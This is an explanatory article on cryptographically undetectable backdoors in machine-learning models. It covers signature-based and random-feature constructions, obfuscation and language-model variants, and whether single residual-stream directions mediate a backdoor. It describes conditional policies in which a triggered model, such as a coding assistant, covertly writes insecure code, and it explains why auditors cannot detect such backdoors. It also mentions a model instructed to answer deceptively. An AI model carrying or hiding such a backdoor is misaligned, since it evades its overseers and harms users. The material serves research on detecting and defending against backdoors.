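# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and linear mediation in language models

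## What is linear mediation, and why would cryptography limit it?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden condition that changes the model's behaviour on certain inputs and leaves it normal on the rest. The trigger is the input, or the feature of an input, that activates the backdoor. For example, someone involved in training a coding assistant might make it write code with a security hole when a request contains one odd phrase, and sound code otherwise. Ordinary testing will probably miss this, since testers who do not know the phrase have no reason to type it. Attackers have a real opportunity to plant backdoors, because most organisations that use large models did not train them, and the companies that did train them relied on text that strangers wrote.

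A backdoored model follows a conditional policy, meaning that it changes its behaviour when a trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise. One part of the model, the verifier, is a yes-or-no function that decides whether the input counts as a trigger. Another part produces the changed behaviour when the answer is yes. The verifier may be as simple as checking for a particular word or as demanding as checking a digital signature. With a signature check, only someone who holds a secret, the backdoor key, can turn an ordinary input into a triggered one.

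The verifier may be hard to compute, but its answer is a single yes or no that has to get from one part of the model to the other. The answer may travel by moving the model's internal activations along one direction, and removing that direction would then disable the backdoor. Single directions have been used to control other behaviours. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, for example, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe work in which one direction steers a chat model towards or away from refusing requests, though they add that such a direction may not capture everything about how the model represents refusal.

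### Directions in the residual stream

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling steps, layer ℓ computes

h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP(h′_ℓ)

Here h is the activation, attention (Attn) moves information between token positions, the MLP (a small network inside the layer) transforms the activation at each position separately, and h′ is the stream after attention adds its output. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added only by adding its negative.

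In the small models discussed below, h has 2,048 coordinates. A direction is a vector v of length one in that space, and the dot product h · v measures how far the activation lies along it. Barez and colleagues explain that nothing in the residual stream singles out the individual coordinates, so a concept may well lie along a direction that mixes all of them. The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that concepts correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

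Two interventions on a running model put a direction to the test. Directional ablation removes the activation's component along v:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Take h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 2, so ablation subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v and is otherwise what it was. The opposite intervention, often called steering, adds the direction with some strength α:

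h′ = h + αv

Researchers often use the difference of means as a candidate for v. This is the average activation on triggered inputs minus the average on untriggered ones, scaled to length one. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should answer.

Plain ablation sets the component along v to zero, which may not be a normal value. If the component is 5 on untriggered inputs and 9 on triggered ones, neither kind of input produces a value of zero, and the model may misbehave there for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) avoids this by measuring from an average μ. The formula becomes h − ((h − μ) · v) v, which sets the component to its average value. For a backdoor, the natural choice of μ is the average over untriggered inputs.

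### Three tests for a mediator

A behaviour is linearly mediated at a specified layer if one direction, or a few, passes three tests. Removing it on triggered inputs stops the triggered behaviour, so it is necessary. Adding it on untriggered inputs produces that behaviour, so it is sufficient. Removing it on untriggered inputs leaves the model's normal behaviour unchanged. "A few" must mean a small number compared with the width of the residual stream, because removing all 2,048 directions can stop any behaviour.

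The necessity test requires the model to otherwise behave normally, because an intervention that wrecks the model also stops the backdoor. The usual safeguard is to repeat the experiment with random directions. Srivastav did this for a harmless behaviour, the language in which a model replies. Pushing Qwen 3.5-2B along a "Chinese" direction at layer 18 made 99.4% of its output characters Chinese, while random pushes of equal size gave 2.7%. However, the push was five times the average gap between English and Chinese activations, and a real Chinese prompt moves the activation by only about one such gap. The result therefore shows that the direction can control the output language, but is weaker evidence that the direction normally controls it.

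Barez and colleagues define sufficiency more strictly than this. They replace the activity of everything outside the candidate component with reference values and measure how much of the behaviour survives. Adding a direction to an otherwise intact model is an easier test to pass, because the rest of the model can still help produce the behaviour. They also warn that a model may still use the information in a direction even if removing that direction changes nothing, because there may be a second copy elsewhere or another route to the same output. This is one reason to allow a few directions instead of only one.

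The result can also depend on which prompts the experimenter chose. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured how strongly directions for 50 concepts affected the output of four language models. At any point, the output was typically sensitive mainly to a few dozen directions out of thousands, and these changed with the text. The same direction could promote its concept in one context and suppress it in another. So finding a direction that mediates a backdoor on short factual questions does not show that it also mediates the backdoor in the middle of a long program.

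### Why the layer needs a name

The last step of a transformer multiplies the final activation h by a fixed matrix to get one score per token in the vocabulary. The score of token a is the dot product w_a · h, where w_a is that token's row of the matrix. If a backdoor switches the next token from a to b, the difference between their scores, (w_b − w_a) · h, must change from negative to positive, so the switch appears as a change in h along the direction w_b − w_a. This is true of every backdoor that works by changing a token, even one whose verifier nobody could reverse-engineer. It follows from the last step being linear and doesn't explain how the model reached its decision.

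Even there, the direction is not guaranteed to pass the three tests. Adding enough of w_b − w_a will raise b's score above a's, but removing the direction makes the two scores equal, so it also erases any preference the model properly had between a and b on ordinary inputs. If a backdoor changes whole paragraphs, the relevant pair of tokens differs from word to word, so no single pair covers the whole change.

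In Srivastav's ablations, whether a single direction appeared to govern the choice of language depended on the layer tested. Qwen wrote 89% of its characters in Chinese on Chinese prompts, and removing the language direction at an early or middle layer did not change that figure. Removing it at layer 24, the last, cut the figure to 17.6%. The same intervention at the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a model from a different developer, cut it from 93.4% to 26%. The failures at middle layers do not prove that the information was missing there, because a later layer can restore what an ablation removes. For a backdoor, the more useful claim is about a layer well before the output, where a direction could carry information about the decision and not just the resulting words.

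### Readable and used

Much of the evidence about what language models represent comes from linear probes, which are classifiers that predict a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a weighted sum of the activations. A probe's success shows that the property can be read from the activations, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the property or that the property's direction is a mediator.

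Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested that step in a setting where the right answer is known. They trained very small transformers (two layers, one attention head each) to continue strings of nested brackets, a task that requires matching each closing bracket to its opener. A probe could read the current nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. But ablating the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its opener reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by almost 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a randomly chosen link.

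In further experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that the models do use the readable directions to help work out where attention should go, even though they don't need them. These are toy models, but in *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Gemma-2-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model that they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. They broke its activations down into thousands of component features and compared the features that a truth probe weighted most with those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only about 12% appeared in both groups. Removing features from this overlap flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

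The reverse mismatch also occurs in image models that count objects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that activations in the middle layers influence the answer although a linear probe can barely read the count from them. The three tests are therefore worth running whether or not a probe finds a trigger.

### What an efficient observer cannot do

Everything so far assumes that somebody has the trigger. Cryptography becomes relevant when the person inspecting the model doesn't have it, and cryptographic results depend on how much computing that person can do. An efficient observer is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n⁵. For n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps finishes in ten thousand steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would run for about forty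 trillion years on a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

Two random sources, such as two procedures for producing a model, are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test accepts their products at nearly the same rate, with a gap that shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of n. The products may still differ a great deal, and an observer with unlimited time might easily tell them apart.

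Most of cryptography depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Given the output for a random input, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Multiplying two large primes is the familiar candidate, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. It is only a candidate because nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

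Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. That question was still open in late November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported that most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. Cryptography needs more than that, because P differing from NP would guarantee only that some instances of some problems are hard, while a one-way function has to be hard to invert on typical inputs. Particular candidates for one-way functions can also fail even if one-way functions exist. On December 2, 2026, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but that these did not pose an immediate and widespread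 threat. Any theorem about backdoors that starts from a cryptographic assumption guarantees its conclusion only if that assumption is true.

The last idea, from learning theory, is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. A class of functions is PAC learnable if an efficient algorithm can use a feasible number of random labelled examples to produce, with high probability, a rule that reaches any desired accuracy on new examples of the same kind. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some functions that are easy to compute are not learnable in this sense. A verifier could be one of them, so a defender could see thousands of inputs labelled "trigger" or "not trigger" and still be no better at recognising the next trigger.

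### The puzzle, and three claims inside it

Cryptographers have proved, on assumptions like these, that no efficient test can detect some backdoors. In certain constructions, this is true even when the observer has all of the model's weights. A fast procedure that took in a model's weights and reported a mediating direction when, and only when, the model had a backdoor would be an efficient test, so no such procedure can exist for those backdoors. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can rely on methods that work by removing one direction.

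The answer depends on which of three claims is at stake, and people often slide from one to another.

The claim that a mediating direction exists is about one model with fixed weights. Anyone who has the trigger can check a proposed direction by running the three tests, and keeping the trigger secret from others doesn't change the result.

Whether someone without the trigger could find the direction depends on the algorithm they use, the information it gets and how long it may run. They can't compute the difference of means, because one of its two averages is taken over triggered inputs and they have none. A direction can therefore fully mediate the backdoor even when only the attacker has a practical way to find it.

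Another claim is that ordinary training tends to produce models with such a direction. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in many small steps to reduce its error on examples. A cryptographer can show that a certain kind of model is possible by writing down its weights by hand, but gradient descent may never reach those weights. If the verifier belongs to a class that no efficient algorithm can learn from random labelled examples, then gradient descent cannot reliably learn it from such examples, because gradient descent is also an efficient algorithm.

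## What did the first proofs of undetectable backdoors establish?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defined undetectable backdoors mathematically and proved that they exist under standard cryptographic assumptions. Earlier research had counted a backdoor as hidden if it evaded the detectors available at the time, even though a better detector might later find it.

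The running example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it withheld from the company. But the company might have built in a way to get any application approved, say by altering the last digits of the amount requested, and might sell that service to applicants. The question is whether the bank could ever find out.

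### A backdoor as a pair of algorithms

The definition begins with an honest training algorithm, Train, which turns labelled data into a classifier h that labels every input +1 or −1. A backdoor for Train consists of two efficient algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor is a dishonest substitute for Train, and returns a classifier h̃ together with a backdoor key k. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a slightly different input x′ that gets the opposite label:

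h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

"Slightly different" means within a fixed distance of x, which may be the number of changed coordinates or the straight-line distance. In the bank's case, Activate is the service the company sells. A coding assistant that reacts to one odd phrase does not meet this definition, because the key has to work on essentially any input the attacker picks.

The backdoor is undetectable if, for any data, the classifiers Backdoor produces are computationally indistinguishable from those Train produces. A backdoored classifier must therefore be about as accurate as an honest one, since otherwise measuring accuracy would distinguish them. If the honest classifier is accurate, triggered inputs must be extremely rare in ordinary data. "Undetectable" is also always relative to a particular Train, so a network with a strange component may stand out among the networks one training method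 produces but not among those from another.

Whether the bank can detect a backdoor depends on how much of the model it can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test that only queries the model can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one. The tester may choose each query based on earlier answers but never sees the weights. A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the two models even with all the weights. This guarantee is stronger because anyone with the weights can also run the model and query it.

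Goldwasser and colleagues define a separate property, non-replicability, for the case where triggered inputs leak out. The definition compares an attacker who has only the model with one who can also give the key holder as many inputs as they like and get back the triggered versions. The backdoor is non-replicable if this access improves the attacker's chance of triggering a new input by no more than a negligible amount. Handing back an input that the key holder triggered doesn't count as success. The comparison is needed because many classifiers have adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that flip the label although nobody planted them. An attacker might find one without learning anything about the backdoor.

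### A backdoor that checks signatures

A simple construction in the paper shows what cryptography has to add. It divides the input's coordinates into n groups and computes the parity of each group, that is, whether an odd number of its coordinates are non-negative. The verifier accepts an input only if all n parities match a secret list of n bits. For n = 100, the chance that a given input matches a randomly chosen list is less than one in 10³⁰, so ordinary testing almost certainly won't trigger the backdoor. But the key holder can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one coordinate in each group.

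This backdoor is weak because checking for the trigger requires the same secret as producing it. Anyone who reads the secret bits out of the network can trigger the backdoor, and someone who sees enough triggered inputs can recover the bits too. The attacker needs a verifier that can be stored in the model without revealing how to satisfy it.

Digital signatures have this property. A signature scheme has a secret signing key and a public verification key. The signer uses the signing key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone with the verification key can check that the signature matches the message. A phone can use this check to confirm that an update came from its manufacturer. The scheme is secure if nobody without the signing key has more than a negligible chance of producing a new valid signature, even after seeing valid signatures on many messages they chose.

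A scheme for signing a single "yes" or "no" shows how a signature can be easy to check but infeasible to forge. The signer picks two secret random numbers, one for "yes" and one for "no", applies a one-way function f to each, and publishes the results. To sign "yes", the signer reveals the "yes" number, which anyone can check by applying f and comparing the answer with the published one. To forge a "no", an attacker would have to invert f on the other published result, which is infeasible. Full schemes handle long messages and many signatures but need no stronger assumption, because cryptographers have proved that secure signature schemes exist if one-way functions do.

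The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues is that, if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is both black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The backdoored classifier treats part of its input as a possible signature on the rest:

- h̃(x) = the label that x requests, if x contains a valid signature;
- h̃(x) = h(x), otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key. If a signature is n bits long, the key holder changes at most n + 1 coordinates, one of which encodes the label they want.

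The honest and backdoored classifiers give the same answer on every input that lacks a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge a signature to notice a difference. Non-replicability follows in much the same way. Each signature covers the rest of its own input and the requested label, so copying it from one loan application to another doesn't work. An observer would have to forge a new signature to make a new triggered input from old ones.

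None of this hides the verifier from someone who reads the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues write that they make "no effort to hide" it. Choi and Wu (2026) explain in *Backdoors in ML Models*, their notes on a lecture by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of Goldwasser's three co-authors, that the backdoor is not white-box undetectable, because someone with the weights could inspect the checking circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version built from a particular family of signatures. Its circuit should look more like an ordinary trained network, but they could not prove that it hides anything.

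The weights still don't tell an auditor how to set the backdoor off. They contain only the verification key, which was safe to publish in the first place. Even with a full description of h̃, no efficient procedure can find a single input on which it differs from the original classifier. An auditor might thus be certain that a model contains a backdoor and be unable to produce one example of it at work. (Whether the auditor could disable it is another question. Goldwasser and colleagues show that such a backdoor can survive further gradient descent, and that averaging the output over noisy copies of the input stops backdoors that rely on small enough changes.)

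### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The paper's other main construction does hide from someone with the weights, but only in a special kind of network. Random Fourier features, a method that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007, uses one hidden layer of m cosine units:

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

h(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x))

The honest algorithm draws every coordinate of each weight vector gᵢ from a standard normal distribution and each offset bᵢ uniformly between 0 and 1. It then keeps these values fixed and trains only the output weights w₁, …, wₘ. The method works because a weighted sum of enough random features can approximate a wide range of functions, with much less computation than older techniques require.

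The dishonest company runs this algorithm on the bank's data without changing it and tampers only with the random numbers. It picks a secret key k and draws the vectors gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, in which every dot product gᵢ · k falls very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 3.5 or −2.5. Under the original distribution, gᵢ · k could take any value.

To trigger the backdoor, the key holder adds k to the input. For a single feature,

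cos(2π(g · (x + k) + b)) = cos(2π(g · x + b) + 2π g · k)

If g · k = j + ½ for some whole number j, the extra angle 2π g · k is j full turns plus half a turn. Full turns change nothing, and half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine, so

φ(x + k) = −φ(x)

For example, if g · x + b = 0.1, the feature is the cosine of 36 degrees, about 0.81. If g · k = 3.5, adding it raises the sum to 3.6, which is three full turns plus 216 degrees, and the feature becomes about −0.81.

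All m features change sign together, so their weighted sum does too, and the label flips. This works for any output weights, including those from training methods designed to resist adversarial examples. Because the dot products are only close to half-integers, each feature is only approximately negated, so the theorem assumes that the honest sum is never too close to zero. If that holds only for some inputs, the key is guaranteed to work on those.

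Unlike the signature construction, this network has no verifier. The key acts on the same cosines that classify ordinary applications. Adding the key twice shifts every feature by a full turn, which restores the original label.

### Why reading the weights doesn't help

Each weight vector gᵢ can be viewed as a point in space. Honestly sampled vectors form a round cloud that is densest in the middle. The company's vectors form a cloud with the same overall shape, but sliced into thin parallel sheets at right angles to k, which is why cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes".

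Anyone who knows k can compute gᵢ · k for each vector and see the half-integers at once. Without k, the sheets are very hard to see because they are close together and blur into an ordinary cloud from almost any other angle. In the paper's construction, a key that changes s input coordinates has length 2√s. If a network has 10,000 input coordinates and the key changes 100 of them, the key has length 20 and the sheets are 1/20 apart, while the cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

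The claim that no efficient algorithm can find the sheets rests on the hardness of Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), a problem that Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced in 2021. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a random vector from a round cloud and z lies between 0 and 1. In one case, z is simply random. In the other, z is the fractional part of

γ(y · s) + a little noise

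where s is a hidden direction and γ a large number. The task is to say which case it is. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for this would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for finding unusually short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Many of the encryption schemes meant to withstand quantum computers depend on that lattice problem being hard. The pancake distribution comes from keeping only those vectors y for which z is close to ½, and the same assumption makes it hard to tell from a round cloud.

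Goldwasser and colleagues then argue by contradiction. Suppose someone had an efficient test for backdoored networks. They could take a batch of vectors of unknown origin, install it as the first layer, train the output weights in the usual way and run the test on the resulting network. The result would show whether the vectors came from a round cloud or from pancakes, but the assumption rules out any efficient way to tell. The argument covers every efficient test, including ones nobody has invented yet. It also covers a tester who has the training data and the random numbers used in training, because those random numbers are the vectors gᵢ.

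Even if the bank demanded a cryptographic proof that the company ran exactly the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, the classifier could still contain the backdoor. The bank would also have to make sure that the random numbers were generated honestly, for instance by supplying them itself.

This backdoor's weakness is that it is replicable. Since x′ = x + k, anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract the original from the changed version to get the key k, which then works on every other application.

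Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, tested the design on small networks. At one typical setting, with 64 input coordinates and 1,200 features, the backdoored network was 68.8% accurate and a clean one 68.4%. The key flipped 87% of predictions, and 99.9% when the researchers held the dot products closer to half-integers. Six standard statistical checks found no significant difference from a clean network, but this only weakly supports the theorem because none of them searched for sheets along an unknown direction. The researchers say that they chose their network sizes, at most 128 input coordinates, for convenience, and that these sizes are not evidence about cryptographic hardness. The hardness result describes what happens as the dimension grows, and does not establish how large a network must be for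 the backdoor to be securely hidden.

### The ReLU variant

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first layer is again random and untrained. The network averages its features and outputs +1 if the average exceeds a threshold.

The dishonest trainer draws the weight vectors from a distribution that is slightly stretched along a secret direction involving only a few coordinates. Moving an input along this direction spreads out the numbers entering the ReLU units. The units set negative numbers to zero and keep positive ones, so a wider spread raises the average output above the threshold. The backdoor can change a classification from −1 to +1 but not the reverse.

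Detecting the stretch is a case of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of finding a direction of unusually high variance that involves few coordinates. Its hardness follows from the planted clique conjecture, which holds that no efficient algorithm can tell a purely random network of acquaintances from one in which someone has secretly introduced all the members of a modest-sized group to one another.

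| Construction | Which models | What the attacker alters | Who cannot detect it | Assumption | Replicable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Any classifier | The model, by adding a signature check | Anyone who can only query the model | One-way functions exist | No |
| Fourier features | One hidden layer of random cosine features | The random numbers used in training | Anyone, even with the weights, data and random numbers | CLWE is hard | Yes, one before-and-after pair reveals the key |
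| ReLU features | One hidden layer of random ReLU features | The random numbers used in training | Anyone, even with the weights, data and random numbers | Sparse PCA is hard | Yes, for the same reason |

No row has both a "no" in the last column and protection against someone who has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure could have a backdoor with both properties.

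### What is the Fourier key worth?

A backdoor key is useful only if it lets its holder do something others can't. Goldwasser and colleagues believed theirs did, arguing that naturally occurring adversarial examples in d dimensions typically require a change of size about √d, while a key holder needs a far smaller one. But they did not analyse how well an attacker without the key could do against the same network.

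Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise this objection in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* and propose a measure of backdoor strength. They define it for a different kind of backdoor, which makes two distinct inputs produce nearly the same output. Strength is the smallest output gap that an outsider can efficiently achieve, divided by the gap that someone with the key can achieve. A value above 1 means the key gives its holder an advantage. By their account, the Fourier-feature key has a strength below 1, so an outsider can efficiently do better without it. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

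A rough calculation suggests how this could happen when the aim is to flip a label. If an attacker adds a vector of length r to the input, the correlation between a random feature's old and new values is e^(−2π²r²), which is less than 1% for r = ½. A random nudge of that length, one-fortieth the length of the key in the earlier example, therefore leaves the features almost unrelated to their old values, and the new label is close to random. An attacker who can query the network need only try a few nudges and keep one that works. The results of Collins and colleagues are consistent with this. The random fake keys they used as a control flipped about 49% of predictions. They read this figure as evidence that the real key is special, and the real key is far more reliable. But the figure also means that someone without a key could flip a typical prediction in about two attempts.

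The ReLU network seems to have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the secret direction has twice the normal variance, and the key holder adds a vector of length 2 along it to an input of length 1. The spread of the numbers entering the ReLU units then rises from about 1 to 3. Adding a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction raises it to about 2.2, which would often be enough to cross the threshold too.

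The objection leaves the undetectability theorem intact but weakens the story about the bank, because applicants would have no reason to buy a service they could replace with a little trial and error. It also weakens a broader conclusion by Goldwasser and colleagues, that undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to certifying any classifier as robust, meaning free of adversarial examples. They argue that even if an honest training method always produced robust classifiers, a backdoored copy would look the same and have an adversarial example near every input. The signature construction supports this argument for someone who can only query the classifier, since it can be added to any robust classifier. For someone with the weights, the argument requires an honest training method that produces robust networks and also allows a white-box undetectable backdoor. Random Fourier features at this scale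 don't appear to be such a method.

### One layer that nobody trains

Both white-box results apply to networks with a single hidden layer of random features, which the honest algorithm never trains. The proofs depend on this because the honest weights then come from a known, simple distribution, and the attacker only has to find another distribution that looks the same and has a secret built in. In a language model, gradient descent changes the weights of every layer, and nobody can write down the resulting distribution. An attacker could still tamper with the initial random weights, but training would then change them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a white-box backdoor planted before training could survive it.

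The key also depends on this setting. Adding k to an input makes sense when the input is a list of real numbers that can each change a little, as Collins and colleagues point out. A prompt is a sequence of tokens, so a small vector can't be added to it, although an attacker with access to the model's internals could add one to the activations.

Neither construction relies on training on bad examples. The signature backdoor requires the attacker to edit the model, and the random-feature backdoors require control of the model's random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that backdoors installed through poisoned data would usually fail to be white-box undetectable, because existing statistical defences already caught some of them. Their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is "impossible" therefore means only that no efficient detector can catch every backdoor that a trainer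 with full control might plant. A detector may still catch the backdoors that a weaker attacker can install.

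## Do the proofs reach deep networks and language models?

The proofs already cover deep networks when an observer can only query the model. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues works with any classifier, regardless of depth. White-box undetectability is harder to extend because the proof requires a precise description of the honest models, and none exists for weights trained by gradient descent.

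Researchers have worked around this by having the honest developer take an extra step that can be described mathematically. Depending on the theorem, the developer obfuscates the finished model, keeps a random first layer that training never touches, or adds noise to the trained weights. The more common that step is in practice, the more relevant the theorem is to ordinary transformers.

### Models that have been through an obfuscator

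An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it still does its job but is very hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a precise and fairly modest version of this, with two requirements. The rewritten program must give the same output as the original on every input, and if two programs of the same size agree on every input, no efficient test can tell their rewritten forms apart. For example, if one program computes (x + 1)² and an equally long one computes x² + 2x + 1, nobody who sees a rewritten version can efficiently work out which formula it came from. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2021 that such obfuscators exist if certain well-studied cryptographic assumptions hold.

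Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) apply this to neural networks in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Their honest developer trains a network by any method, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit, turns the result back into a network and releases only that final network. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, every such pipeline allows a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable, a combination that Goldwasser and colleagues did not achieve. The key holder can bring the output as close as they like to a value of their choice by changing each input coordinate only slightly.

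The proof turns the honest model into the backdoored one in two steps, neither of which an efficient test can detect. The first step adds a check that no input can pass. The model's outputs stay the same, so after obfuscation no efficient test can reveal whether the check is there. The second step replaces this check with one that only someone with a secret can pass. Cryptographic techniques can produce such pairs of checks that no efficient test can distinguish.

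In this comparison the honest model is itself obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that a company might well obfuscate a model before release to protect its trade secrets and training data. But a bank that expected an ordinary network would immediately notice an obfuscated one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover models whose weights are released as training left them. Bogdanov and colleagues call these honest models contrived, since each has to contain an obfuscated circuit, and add that the constructions are far too inefficient for practical use. Kalavasis and colleagues themselves describe them as purely theoretical.

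### The language-model version

The same paper has a theorem about language models, which it treats as functions from a limited number of tokens to a probability for each possible next token. The backdoored model behaves like the honest one on ordinary prompts and like a second, malicious language model when the prompt contains a hidden secret. This is a full conditional policy, and the changed behaviour can be anything a language model of feasible size can do. Of the white-box theorems discussed here, this one comes closest to the coding assistant that writes insecure code when triggered.

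The theorem also assumes that a steganographic function exists, meaning one that can hide a secret in a prompt so that the model can recover it. Kalavasis and colleagues do not construct such a function. Their formal definition requires only that recovery always works. They clearly intend the altered prompt to keep its meaning and look normal, but the definition doesn't require either, so the theorem doesn't establish how conspicuous a triggered prompt would be.

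The proofs also leave non-replicability open for language models. An image or a loan application has low-order digits that can carry a signature unnoticed, but text has no obvious equivalent. In the version proved for language models, every triggered prompt carries the same secret, so someone who obtains one leaked prompt might be able to make more.

This pipeline can take any transformer as input, but it outputs a network that imitates obfuscated logic gates, not a transformer. The conversion does not preserve the original model's residual stream, so it is unclear what it would mean to look for a mediating direction "at layer 18" of the released network.

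### Deep networks with a frozen first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, do without obfuscation. Their theorem covers every efficient training algorithm whose networks meet three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the n input coordinates by an m-by-n matrix of independent normal random numbers. Here m is much smaller than n, so the layer compresses the input, and training never changes it.
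- The remaining layers, taken together, neither stretch nor shrink distances by much. Training can otherwise change them freely.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

A dishonest trainer can then produce a network of the same kind together with a key. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the theorem guarantees that

statistical distance ≤ √(m/n)

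backdoor strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm))

The statistical distance is the largest gap in acceptance rates between honest and backdoored networks that any test could achieve, even with unlimited time. Strength, as before, is the outsider's smallest achievable output gap divided by the key holder's. The number β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. The bound on strength assumes that learning with errors (LWE) is hard, while the bound on statistical distance needs no cryptographic assumption. LWE is an older relative of the CLWE problem behind the Fourier-feature backdoor.

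If n = 10,000 and m = 100, the distance is at most about √0.01 = 0.1, and the strength, ignoring the other factors, is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Someone who receives a network that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored could then guess correctly at most about 55% of the time. This advantage is small but not negligible in the cryptographer's sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that a quick test can achieve an advantage of that order. The test adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, and the total is slightly lower, on average, in a backdoored network.

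The factors we dropped matter a lot at this size. In one of the paper's illustrations, m is the square root of n and the depth is the fourth root of n, which gives ten layers here. The networks use leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant, commonly 0.01, instead of setting them to zero. Ten layers of these can shrink distances by a factor of 10²⁰, and √(nm) reduces the guaranteed strength by another factor of 1,000. About 10⁷ is left if the later weight matrices stretch every direction equally. If each of these nine matrices stretches some directions six times as much as others, the guaranteed strength falls to about 1, which makes the key useless. The guaranteed strength does become enormous as n grows.

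It is only a lower bound, and the true advantage may be much larger. In tests on a single layer with 100 inputs, the key did hundreds of millions of times better than the best search algorithm that Bogdanov and colleagues tried. But they planted keys so strong that the statistical guarantee no longer applied, and they leave open whether efficient tests would still fail. The guarantee is also weak for their demonstration on small pictures of clothing. It compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is 0.57, and a distance that large would let a tester guess right almost 80% of the time.

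### Why this is not a hidden instruction

The key's holder uses it by adding it to an input, which moves every coordinate up or down by one. In the example above, the new input is at a distance of 100 from the old one, but the network's output hardly changes. The backdoor contains no verifier and no changed behaviour, so it is not a conditional policy, and the three tests for a mediator do not apply. It could still do harm, for instance by making a matching system treat two quite different items as the same.

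Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, and anyone with unlimited time could find them by exhaustive search. The dishonest trainer's advantage is that they already know one pair.

The constraints also prevent the theorem from applying to transformers. A language model's first layer is normally a table of token vectors trained along with the rest of the model. Its later layers must be able to bring different inputs close together, since many prompts should lead to the same next word. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that even an ordinary image classifier breaks the distance constraint when it narrows to ten output classes, and their demonstration uses a model that outputs a long vector instead. They correctly count text among the inputs that are already discrete, but this key, like the Fourier key, cannot be added to a prompt.

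### Do ordinary network parts carry cryptographic hardness?

Bogdanov and colleagues conclude more broadly that natural neural networks "inherently possess cryptographic properties." Cryptographic functions usually need careful design, and a small change can ruin their security. Random compressing matrices were a standard tool for shrinking data long before they were used to hide backdoors. Yet finding two whole-number inputs that such a matrix maps to almost the same output is as hard as lattice problems on which much of modern cryptography relies.

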